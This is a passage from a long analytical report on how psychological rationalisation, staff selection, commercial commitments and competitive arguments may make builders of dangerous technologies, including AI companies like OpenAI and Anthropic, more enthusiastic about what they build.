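Later experiments that avoid this flaw have still found that choosing changes preferences, so the criticism weakens the older evidence but doesn't overturn the idea. *Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* looked for cultural differences in the 39-laboratory data because of similar doubts about free-choice experiments, which most earlier work on those differences had used.

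Historians can make the same mistake with public statements. Lewis Strauss, for instance, had supported the hydrogen bomb in an earlier memorandum, but his public statements alone make him look like a convert.

### Learning to like what seems unavoidable

"A rival will build it anyway" is both an excuse for building a technology and a forecast that it will arrive regardless. Dissonance theory is mainly about the excuse. Several psychologists have studied the effect of the forecast and suggest that people come to like an outcome more as it seems more certain, even if they had no part in bringing it about.

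Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, surveyed 288 people in California in the week before the 2000 US presidential election. Each read a supposed expert forecast, ranging from a clear win for Al Gore to a clear win for George W. Bush, and rated how desirable each man's presidency would be. The more likely a Gore victory seemed, the higher Republicans rated Gore and the lower they rated Bush. Democrats' ratings shifted in much the same way, though the increase in their ratings of Bush was weaker and could have been due to chance. Independents' ratings did not change. Party loyalty explained several times as much of the variation in ratings as the forecasts did.

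In a second experiment, Kay and colleagues told 203 Stanford students that a change in tuition fees had a 20%, 50% or 80% chance of happening. The more likely a large increase seemed, the less the students disliked it. The likelihood of a small change made no difference, which suggests that people rationalise only what matters to them.

*Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) found that whether people came to favour a restriction could depend on whether it was certain to happen. The researchers told 76 students that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Some students also read that the government would definitely introduce the limits, and others that it would probably do so, subject to a majority vote by officials. Compared with students who read about no decision, frequent drivers were more favourable to the limits when they were certain (a standardised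 effect of 0.41) and less favourable when they were only likely (−0.40). Students who seldom drove showed neither reaction.

A second experiment asked 258 Americans about a ban on using mobile phones while driving. Those who thought a ban in the United States was certain attached less importance to using a phone in the car. Those who thought it was only likely attached more importance to it, even when they read that officials were quite unlikely to reject the ban. Neither effect appeared when the ban was in India. The first experiment had about 25 people per group and the second about 32, so these studies are nearly as small as the ones that failed to replicate in 39 laboratories.

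The psychologist Kristin Laurin then looked at real events. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* gives the numbers:

| Event | People surveyed | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's ban on selling plastic water bottles | 29 the day before, 50 the following week | More favourable views of the ban |
| Ontario's ban on smoking in parks and on patios | 127 smokers just before, 121 just after | Smokers played down how much they had smoked in those places |
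| Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017 | 621 Americans, three times | Nearly twice as many became more positive about Trump as became more negative |

The inauguration study is the strongest of the three because it was larger, followed the same people and had a published plan. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *People Rationalize Policies as Soon as They Take Effect*, the shift appeared even among people who thought Trump had performed badly that day, so it was probably not a response to good news. But about a third of the people whose views changed became more negative, and the last survey took place within three days. The bottle study compared different people before and after, and the Ontario smokers changed how they described their own habits, which isn't the same as approving of the ban.

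A much larger survey also found that people favour existing arrangements. Hamrak and Simonovits (2026), in *Status quo bias drives public support for drug policy in the USA*, asked 5,053 Americans about real drugs and imaginary ones with the same properties. Support for legality was about 39 points higher for drugs that are already legal than for their imaginary equivalents. Information about harm reduced this gap by about 18 points. The survey doesn't show anyone changing their mind over time, and people may reasonably trust a familiar substance more than one they have never heard of. But it suggests that evidence of danger can offset much of the advantage of being established.

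People who accept the argument from competitive necessity believe the technology is coming whatever they do, and that belief should trigger this kind of rationalisation. The more likely a rival seems to build the technology, the more people should come to like it. Dissonance theory predicts the opposite, because a more credible rival also gives people a better excuse for building it, so they have less need to convince themselves that they like it.

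The same process could help safety limits. If Laurin and colleagues are right, a limit that is certain to take effect should become more acceptable to the people it restricts, while a limit still under debate should provoke them. Studies of smoking bans offer some support. In *Expectations and changing attitudes of bar workers*, a study of Scotland's ban, 71% of workers over 30 expected it to hurt business, but afterwards only 23% thought it had. They had seen how busy their bars were, however, so they may just have learned that they were wrong. *Evaluating a tobacco-free university policy* reports that support for a tobacco ban among smokers at a Lebanese university rose from 66% to 73% within a year, which could be chance, and that the share who wanted exceptions fell from 79% to 59%, which is probably too large a change to be chance.

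The 2002 and 2012 experiments don't fully agree. People liked a large tuition rise more when it was more probable, but a ban that was only likely made people more hostile. This may be because a ban takes away a freedom and a price rise doesn't. If so, people could gradually come to accept a new technology as its arrival seemed more likely, but they would increasingly resist a treaty restricting it until the treaty became certain. This would put limits at a disadvantage for as long as negotiations lasted, but no experiment has compared the two directly.

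### Spending more on a failing project

Responsibility for a decision can also make people reluctant to reverse it. In a 1976 experiment, the psychologist Barry Staw asked business students to act as an executive deciding which of two divisions should get extra research money. They then learned how the chosen division had performed and divided another $20 million. Students who had seen good results, or whose predecessor had made the first decision, gave the same division roughly $9 million on average. Students who had made the first decision themselves and seen it turn out badly gave it about $13 million, a pattern psychologists call escalation of commitment.

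Escalation can keep a project going without anyone liking it. But people who want more money for a struggling project have to explain why it deserves the money, and they may persuade themselves as they do.

Itamar Simonson and Staw compared several ways to reduce escalation in 1992. Students escalated less when they set minimum targets beforehand and planned to change course if the project missed them. They also escalated less when they expected others to judge how they made the decision rather than how it turned out, and when a bad result was less threatening to them.

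Such remedies may work less well outside the classroom. Kenneth Dunegan and colleagues tested two in a working organisation. Giving later decisions to someone who had not made the first one reduced escalation under some conditions, but lowering the risk of project failure did not.

The finding about separate decision-makers matches the history fairly well. Kennedy could cancel the nuclear aircraft without admitting a mistake of his own. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued the Fermi reactor's construction permit, would also have to decide on its operating licence. If the permit had stated which test results would rule out a licence, the commissioners could have refused one without seeming to break faith with a company that had spent millions of dollars at their encouragement.

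### From students to officials

Builders of dangerous technologies differ from these students and voters in several ways, and the differences don't all point in the same direction.

A high salary should reduce dissonance, because it gives people a good reason to do unpleasant work. But Kay and colleagues found rationalisation only among people with a stake in the outcome, and executives and officials have far more at stake than a student worried about fees. People who approve a project also usually expect to answer for it, which makes them more likely to increase their commitment to it. On balance, high stakes probably make rationalisation more likely, but we can't tell from these experiments by how much.

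Magic Lab's *Rationalization*, a summary of work by Laurin's research group, notes that people are more likely to rationalise what they can't change. A voter can't do much about who becomes president, but a head of government can propose a treaty and a chief executive can cancel a product. A junior engineer should therefore be more prone to rationalising than the person in charge. But a leader who believes that rivals will go ahead regardless may feel just as powerless, and the argument from competitive necessity encourages that belief. This could be tested, since leaders' enthusiasm should rise when an agreement looks hopeless and fall when one seems achievable.

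Time could also make a large difference. The students gave their opinions minutes after the experiment, while Lewis Strauss spent years defending the hydrogen bomb. Small shifts might add up over a career, or people might run out of arguments that still persuade them. Repeated confidential interviews with weapon designers, starting on their first day on a project, would settle the question, but nobody has done them.

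The students had little to gain by pretending, because their answers seemed confidential. The interviewer at Stanford seemed to have nothing to do with the experiment, and the students at the 39 laboratories typed their answers into a computer. Officials and executives often do have something to gain by pretending, so an experiment can show that rationalisation is possible, but not that it explains a particular official's praise for a weapon.

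The laboratory experiments also found much smaller changes in attitude than this hypothesis requires. For example, Republicans who warmed to Gore still preferred Bush. Most of the experiments show people becoming less hostile to something, which may be enough to make them stop resisting it. Oppenheimer's position after 1951 was closer to acquiescence than to praise.

Magic Lab adds that people find it harder to rationalise when they can catch themselves doing it. A builder who wrote down their objections at the start and reread them every year would have a better chance of noticing a change of mind that no new evidence explained. Lilienthal caught himself rationalising, but too late to affect his decisions in office.

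## How can an organisation grow more enthusiastic when nobody in it changes their mind?

An organisation can become more enthusiastic about a technology without any of its members rationalising. Doubters may leave and enthusiasts take their places. Managers may promise more because optimism raises money, sign contracts that make stopping too expensive, or rewrite the organisation's goals to suit the technology it already has. Leading AI companies showed some signs of all this in 2026, but many of the people who stayed were about as alarmed as those who resigned.

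### Who joins and who leaves

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider gave the standard account of selection in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who seem to fit, and those who fit badly tend to leave, so the staff grow more alike. In 1998 Schneider and colleagues compared the personalities of about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations and found that managers resembled their colleagues more than they resembled managers elsewhere. But the managers took the personality test only once, so working together may also have made them alike.

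Suppose that a company has a staff of 100, half of them enthusiasts and half doubters. Each year 5% of the enthusiasts and 20% of the doubters leave. The company replaces them all, and 80% of the replacements are enthusiasts. If there are E enthusiasts this year, next year there will be

0.95E + 0.8 × [0.05E + 0.2 × (100 − E)] = 0.83E + 16.

| Year | Enthusiasts | Staff who leave over the next year |
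|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 57.5 | 11.4 |
| 5 | 76.7 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 87.3 | 6.9 |
| Long run | 94.1 | 5.9 |

Suppose nobody in a company ever changes their mind, but doubters tend to leave. Fewer people leave each year because fewer doubters remain. Low turnover is therefore not evidence against selection, and may even result from it.

Biased hiring would have a large effect by itself. If enthusiasts and doubters both left at a rate of 12.5% a year but 80% of recruits were still enthusiasts, enthusiasts would make up 65% of the staff after five years and eventually 80%. The figures would be exactly the same if hiring were even-handed and only the leaving were biased.

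These rates of leaving are realistic. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports an analysis by SignalFire, a venture capital firm, of people whom AI companies hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic still employed 80% of its hires two years after they joined, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. That works out at about 11% leaving each year at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. The analysis doesn't show what the leavers thought about AI.

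In a fast-growing company, hiring affects the balance of opinion much more than departures do. According to figures in Fortune (2026) from Zeki, a firm that tracks technical talent, Anthropic hired 22 people in research and advanced engineering in 2025 for each one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. Suppose that an evenly split research staff of 100 loses five people, all doubters, and hires 110. The share of enthusiasts rises to only 51% if the recruits are evenly split too, but to 67% if 80% of them are enthusiasts. Anthropic's hiring is therefore a better place to look for selection effects than its resignations, which attract more publicity.

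### Promises that attract money

Sociologists of expectations study how claims about a technology's future affect its development. In *Promising Technology* (1993), one of the field's founding works, Harro van Lente argued that promises attract money and allies, and that researchers then have to try to keep those promises. Van Lente and Arie Rip traced an example in *The Rise of Membrane Technology* (1998). "Membrane technology" began largely as a label that Dutch researchers and officials used when promising results, and it became a real field as funding programmes formed around it.

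Companies usually recruit more easily by talking about their hopes than about their fears, and few investors want to hear that a product is a regrettable necessity. A company's public statements can therefore become more hopeful even though its scientists haven't changed their minds.

Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public is a recent example. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. Seven weeks earlier, the head of Anthropic's alignment science team had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Companies write such filings for investors, with lawyers'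 help, so the difference in tone is weak evidence that anyone at Anthropic has become less worried.

In AI, at least, people can also join a company because they are worried about the technology. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes joining Anthropic to help design its model's character, after years of research for a philanthropic funder into whether AI would arrive soon and turn out badly. A company that warns about its own product can attract both worried researchers and optimistic investors.

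### Commitments that make it hard to stop

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the way jobs, suppliers, skills and budgets come to depend on a technology. His 1969 article *Technological Momentum in History* follows the German chemical company BASF, which learned before the First World War to make ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen at high pressure. The company expanded production during the war because Germany needed ammonia to make explosives.

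After the First World War, BASF had engineers and equipment without enough work. The engineers used similar methods to make methanol and then petrol from coal, but the petrol cost far more than petrol from imported oil. In December 1933 IG Farben, the larger company that BASF had joined, signed a contract in which the Nazi government guaranteed the price and sale of its synthetic petrol. Hughes argued that the company's investment in staff and equipment helped push it into this deal.

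AI companies have made much larger commitments. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about 12 years of revenue. The burden is lighter than this suggests because revenue had grown by 45% in three months, but the company needs that growth to continue to meet its commitments, so a long slowdown would be expensive even if every employee wanted one.

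Momentum is a better explanation of why people keep building something than of why they praise it. But people whose jobs depend on a project have to defend its budget, and arguing for something can make people like it a little more, as the previous section described.

### Goals that follow the technology

In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner described a further process that he called reverse adaptation, "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". For example, a large technical organisation that has finished its original job may look for a new mission that suits what it can already do.

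Project Plowshare is a good example of reverse adaptation, in which an organisation changes its goals to suit the technology it already has. American weapons laboratories had hydrogen bombs and looked for harbours to dig with them. The army's Chemical Warfare Service did something similar when it advertised insecticides after 1918. Reverse adaptation resembles rationalisation, but it can happen entirely in budget requests and mission statements, and new employees may mistake the revised goal for the original one.

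Shaya Zarkesh describes something close to this in his complaint about Anthropic's insistence on leading the race. According to Faisal, Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, later led the team responsible for its internal research infrastructure, and left around September 2026, partly because he no longer felt confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. If Zarkesh is right, staying ahead began as a way to make AI safer and has become a goal in itself. But people at Anthropic can sincerely believe that a lead still helps with safety, and while the company has rivals, an outsider can't easily tell whether it wants the lead for safety or for its own sake.

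### The resignations of 2026

Several worried employees left the leading companies within about six weeks. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses risks from AI systems. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training new models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September. By early October, David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of safety reports for 12 launches.

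Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" in a post that Revkin (2026) reprints in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake. He thought people at Anthropic had, but that they believed they had to build the technology themselves because nobody else would act responsibly.

The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes Robinson as saying that AI companies aren't being "nearly careful enough". He argued in The Atlantic that OpenAI's habit of releasing products and then fixing the problems guarantees periodic failures, and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

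According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), Robinson said that after three and a half years he was one of OpenAI's longest-serving employees. Most of his colleagues must therefore have joined after he did. With staff that new, the average opinion at a company could change completely in a few years without anyone changing their mind.

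Selection predicts that frightened researchers will resign, but their resignations are weak evidence for it. Newspapers report these resignations and ignore people who leave for better pay, so nobody outside the companies knows whether doubters are leaving at a higher rate than enthusiasts.

Many of those who stayed are frightened too. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) describes many former colleagues as terrified. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's alignment science lead, replied to Coxon with "Jacob is correct here" and gave the estimate of more than 10% mentioned above. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies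 are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports both replies, and a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for ways to slow automated AI development.

If doubters were steadily leaving, long-serving staff should be the most enthusiastic, but Marks reports nearly the opposite. This is only one person's impression. Senior staff may be more worried because they know more about the risks, or because of who chose to enter the field early. Benton points out that Hubinger started working on these dangers long before language models were lucrative. People who joined the field then were often those who feared AI most, whereas a recent recruit may just want an interesting and well-paid job. Anthropic could therefore be growing more enthusiastic through hiring, even if all its worried veterans stay.

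Worried people may also be moving from one company to another. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse. If those who moved were mostly the more worried ones, average enthusiasm rose at OpenAI and fell at Anthropic, while the average across both companies stayed the same. That would fit Coxon's description of the two companies, but SignalFire didn't ask about motives, and thought some engineers moved because Anthropic was the fashionable new company.

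Surveys don't show whether company staff are unusually enthusiastic about AI. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster from AI at 10% or more. Hubinger's estimate is therefore not unusual outside the companies, but nobody has published a comparable survey of the people inside them. Even that survey wouldn't show how enthusiastic they are, because someone can fear a 10% chance of extinction and still think AI would be worth building without any rivals.

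Shares make it harder to infer opinions from who stays. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that at least 400 early hires will be worth $100 million or more. Employees usually have to stay for a set period before they own their shares outright, so a doubter has a strong reason to stay until then. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), Coxon left two months before he would have owned any of his shares, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as a way of raising their value. If many worried employees leave soon after they can sell, that will suggest money was keeping them there.

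Selection could also affect who controls Anthropic. Its filing gives employees a class of shares with votes on a few matters. A trust with no financial stake in the company will generally choose most of the company's directors, but by Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's ability to restrain the company would depend partly on who still works there.

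### Should worried employees leave?

In an article for Transformer on 8 October, Yoshua Bengio (2026), one of the founders of modern AI, told researchers that if they truly put safety first, it was time to leave the companies building the most capable models. He argued that safety work there was not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicted with the goal of making the next model easier to release.

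Bengio admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could keep doing work he loved. He changed course after OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. His confession of rationalisation is as direct as Lilienthal's, and he made it while he could still act on it. He also has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit AI developer that needs researchers, and the article invites readers to join efforts like it.

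The main objection is that the companies would lose the people most likely to restrain them. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's quality are often the first to leave, and that it then loses their criticism. In the staffing example, if ten doubters followed Bengio's advice at once, eight enthusiasts and two doubters would replace them. Benton describes safety researchers who feel caught between this outcome and taking part in something that may do enormous harm. Bengio grants that insiders have far more information and resources than the public.

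Doubters restrain a company only if they object to what it does and somebody listens. James Thomson, a former US government official who had worked on Asia policy, wrote in 1968 that officials with doubts about the Vietnam War had fallen into an "effectiveness trap". They kept quiet to stay influential, and went on keeping quiet. Coxon saw something similar at Anthropic. In an interview with Time that Bengio quotes, he described an "atmosphere of almost resignation", in which people accepted the race and tried to make their own work as safe as they could. Safety staff also work for companies that sell AI, so their position is a little like that of regulators at the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to both promote and regulate nuclear power.

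The argument for staying is strongest for someone able and willing to delay a dangerous release, and much weaker for someone like Coxon, whose job was to make models more capable. Replacing him with an enthusiast removes no safety check, and Antonin reports that Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views, far more attention than an internal complaint would have had. Later resignations will probably attract less. Benton's choice avoids part of the dilemma, since an outside evaluator can keep examining the companies without depending on them for a salary, though only if they give it access.

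Coxon asked whether other researchers should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. They could do the latter without leaving, and he didn't tell them to resign.

### Telling selection from persuasion

The surest way to separate selection from persuasion is to question the same people repeatedly, starting before they join and continuing after they leave. Without early answers, even a survey of veterans can mislead. In the staffing example, half of the original 100 employees were enthusiasts. After five years, about 55 of the 100 remain, and 70% of them are enthusiasts. The share rose because more doubters than enthusiasts left, and none of those who stayed changed their minds. A survey taken only at the end could make it look as if some doubters had been persuaded.

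Joshua Jackson and colleagues did such a study of German military recruits in 2012. They had tested young men's personalities at school, before some went into the army and others did civilian service. Those who chose the army were already less agreeable (less trusting and cooperative), and after training the gap had widened. It was still there several years later. So the army both attracted less agreeable men and made them less agreeable. Attitudes to a technology may well change more easily than personality does, so persuasion would have more room to work.

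An AI company could run a similar study by asking new employees, in confidence, whether they would want the technology built if nobody else were building it, and repeating the question every year. If selection alone explained the rise in enthusiasm, each person's answer would stay about the same, and those who left would have been less enthusiastic from the start. If people were being persuaded, those who stayed would become more enthusiastic. The timing of changes would also help separate the two explanations, since a jump in average enthusiasm after a burst of hiring suggests selection, while a jump among existing staff after a rival's breakthrough suggests that competition is changing their minds.

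No AI company has published anything like this. The best substitute is what the same named people have said over many years, and the chief executives have the longest public record. Sam Altman has run OpenAI since 2019 and Dario Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding, so staff turnover can't directly explain a change in what either says.

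## How have the reasons given for building AI changed?

Of the two chief executives, Altman comes closer to having moved from arguments about competition to enthusiasm. In early 2015 he called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that May he proposed building it because somebody else would do so anyway. By 2025 he was promising abundance. Amodei says he entered the field hoping to speed up medicine and discovered the dangers later. US officials have for years cited competition with China as a reason to build AI, and since 2025 they have also promised prosperity.

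### Someone other than Google

In early 2015, when Sam Altman ran the start-up funder Y Combinator and had no AI company, he wrote two blog posts about superhuman AI, reprinted in *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence*. He thought such a system could wipe people out without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands. In one short paragraph near the end, he granted that it might solve many of humanity's problems, but said that this was "not the default case". He wanted governments to regulate it. Some people feared that regulation would let another country build it first, but he thought American companies were too far ahead for a little regulation to matter.

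On 25 May Altman wrote to Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives*. If it was going to happen anyway, he added, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would pay its staff like a start-up, give the technology to the world through a non-profit, and support all regulation.

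Altman's email to Musk argues from competitive necessity, while the reluctance appears in the blog posts. Because the email was private and predates any product, it is better evidence of his reasons than most public statements. But Altman was looking for a backer and had picked an argument likely to appeal to Musk. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that Musk's colleagues later described him as worried that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, could create an "AGI dictatorship".

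Altman also became hopeful quickly. On 24 June, 30 days after the first email, he told Musk that the project should aim to build the first general AI, for the sake of "individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". OpenAI did not exist yet, so he had no career or investment there to justify. He may have been excited all along.

When OpenAI launched on 11 December, its founders wrote that human-level AI could bring enormous benefits or enormous damage, and that a leading research institution should put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. They did not mention Google or say that AI was impossible to stop.

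They also wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", according to the copy in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015). MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. The version now on the company's website (OpenAI, 2015) reads only "as possible". The difference may just be a careless edit, but it is a good reason to check early statements against copies made at the time.

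### From the charter to "too cheap to meter"

OpenAI has gone on using both kinds of reason, but the benefits have become more prominent.

| Date | Statement | Rivals and inevitability | Promised benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2015 | Altman's email to Musk | Nobody can stop AI, and Google shouldn't be first | The technology would belong to the world |
| December 2015 | Launch statement | None | Enormous, but so is the possible damage |
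| 2018 | Charter | Fear of a hurried race | Benefits for all of humanity |
| May 2023 | Essay on superintelligence | Given second: stopping it would be risky and difficult | Given first: a "much better world" |
| September 2024 | Altman's "The Intelligence Age" | Wars over AI if it stays scarce | "Massive prosperity" |
| June 2025 | Altman's "The Gentle Singularity" | None | Abundant intelligence and energy |
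| April 2026 | Altman's "Our principles" | A few companies could end up with all the power | Widespread flourishing |

In its charter, OpenAI added a new reason for building AI. It said it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AI affected society, because advocating good policy from outside would not be enough. An organisation that reasons this way has to compete even if it dislikes competition. OpenAI did promise in the charter to stop competing with a safety-minded project that came close to AGI first.

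In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever give two reasons for building the technology. The first is that it will make the world much better. The second is that stopping it would take something like worldwide surveillance, and even that might not work. The first reason would hold even if OpenAI had no rivals, so Altman had clearly endorsed the technology by May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out.

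Praise for AI then grew. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) reports that Altman, in "The Intelligence Age", predicted superintelligence within "a few thousand days". He also warned that without enough data centres and power, AI would be a scarce resource "that wars get fought over" (Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024)). This argument uses the risk of war as a reason to build more AI, whoever the enemy is.

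In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman wrote that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp", echoing Lewis Strauss's promise about nuclear electricity. He named no rival and discussed the dangers briefly near the end, roughly where his 2015 posts had discussed the benefits. But he still thought the best course was to solve the alignment problem first, meaning to ensure that AI systems do what people really want.

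Altman's blog in 2025 gave little sign that he was worried about rivals, but OpenAI stressed competition with China when it addressed the US government. That year it sent the Trump administration its suggestions for a national AI plan, and Transformer found more than 30 references to China in them, with at least one in every proposal. The company used the rivalry to argue for faster construction of data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules on training data.

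### Did Altman change his mind?

When asked in 2025 about his personal motive for starting OpenAI, Sam Altman said he had always believed AGI could be one of the most exciting and positive things anybody could ever do, if people could make it "a net good force in the world" (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*).

The 2015 posts partly support him, since he saw the benefits then. But he didn't expect them by default, and ten years later he wrote that most of the path ahead "is now lit". He seems to have become more confident that AI would turn out well, and much more inclined to talk about it.

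Altman may have learned from experience. In *Our principles* (2026), he recalled that OpenAI had once hesitated to release GPT-2, an early language model, over worries that proved "misplaced". That lesson is fair for GPT-2, which could do little beyond writing short passages of text, but it is almost no evidence about the superhuman systems that frightened him in 2015.

If Altman was learning, bad news should also have made him less hopeful, and in late 2026 it did to some extent. After a year of security incidents, he asked on 30 November for limits on how far superintelligence could outstrip people. His fear had returned, but he still endorsed building the technology. The blog post accompanying his request called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", as Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

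The need to raise money could also explain the growing optimism. In *Our principles*, Altman attributes OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, while its revenue was relatively small, to a "fundamental belief in a future of universal prosperity". To pay for these purchases, OpenAI needs investors who share that belief, which gives Altman a reason to promote it whether or not he has always held it.

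Altman's opposition to concentrated control of AI has barely changed. In 2015 he did not want Google to control AI alone, and in 2026 he did not want "a small handful of companies" to control it, although OpenAI was by then one of them. In April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy was to share the technology so that nobody had the ring. Desmarais (2026) quotes this in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, and notes that OpenAI's new principles no longer include the promise to step aside for a safer project.

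### Anthropic's reasons

Researchers alarmed by the pace of OpenAI's progress left and founded Anthropic in 2021. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who had trained as a biologist, recalls joining the AI field in 2014 because he thought it would become the best way to find treatments for disease. He soon saw serious risks too, and asked himself whether to work in the field at all.

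This is a recollection by an executive whose company is about to sell shares. Altman's 2015 posts support a small part of it. He thanked several people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", so Amodei was discussing the dangers years before he had a company. The thanks don't show whether Amodei agreed with Altman or how hopeful he was.

In its 2023 statement of its core views on AI safety, Anthropic was not confident that AI would go well, and it justified building advanced models largely by the need to study them. A year later, in "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei described enormous advances in biology, economic development and peace. He also proposed that democracies develop AI quickly while denying rivals the necessary chips, and then offer authoritarian countries a share of the benefits if they liberalised.

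Amodei may not have become more hopeful between those two documents. He explained in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that he wrote the earlier essay because he thought people needed "something inspiring to fight for". In the 2026 essay he turned to the risks and called the period ahead "both turbulent and inevitable".

His arguments about rivals became more forceful over the same years. In early 2025 an interviewer for ChinaTalk asked how his support for export controls fitted with his earlier warnings about races. He replied that they weren't really opposed, and that he worried about the United States and China being evenly matched. A clear American lead might leave more time for safety, but China has just as much reason to refuse to be behind.

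In June 2026 Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI would probably become the dominant source of any nation's military and economic power. He wrote that a country three years behind could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

By September, Amodei was giving both reasons in one sentence, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits" or leaves AI to authoritarian powers. He opened with the benefits, and mentioned that his father had died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. His interest in those benefits has nothing to do with China, and it is hard to dismiss as an excuse for a race.

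### The race to the top

Amodei uses "race to the top" to mean that one responsible company can make the others safer. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which competitors can copy. Its reputation attracts good researchers, so competitors have to match its practices to recruit. When new employees joined because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

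He admits that the strategy has a drawback. It works best if Anthropic leads the field, but leading also speeds the field up. Suppose that without Anthropic the industry would have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If the company's example reduces that risk by a fifth, it falls to 8%. If its presence also speeds up development enough to raise the 8% by more than a quarter, the risk is back above 10% and the world would be safer without Anthropic, though nobody has measured either effect.

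In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic's example encourages others to join both races, and that the company could still set a good example from second place. Amodei concedes the second point in a footnote, though he thinks the effect would be weaker. Mowshowitz also suspects that job candidates exaggerate how much a practice matters to them to fit in at Anthropic.

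He writes that what frustrates him most about these essays is that they open with AI's great potential and claim that it will turn out well if everyone does their job, which Amodei asserts more than he argues. This criticism is largely fair. Amodei gives good reasons to think that careful training and testing reduce the danger, but he also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", which doesn't follow, because a risk can be reduced and still be large.

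Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. That would give Amodei a motive to rationalise, but the belief could still be true. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is consistent with his fear of authoritarian states, since an uncontrollable AI would be a disaster whoever built it. But the promise is hard to judge without knowing what evidence would change his mind.

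*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points to a commercial motive for Amodei's proposal to slow the AI race. Anthropic was ahead commercially at the time, so it could recommend restraint at little risk to itself. It was also preparing to sell shares while talking of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf thinks the concern behind the proposal may still be genuine.

### Who promoted the race with China?

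Americans began to worry about losing an AI race to China in 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted the country to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Yi-Ling Lu, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues studied how American technology companies used this fear, and Transformer's article draws on their work. It lists several people and companies that warned of the race and had something to gain from it:

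| Who | What they said | What they sought or gained |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, 2017 | China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Asked for billions of dollars in government funding |
| Palantir, a data company | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia do | Defence contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Scale AI, which supplies training data | China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States | A $249 million defence contract in 2022 |
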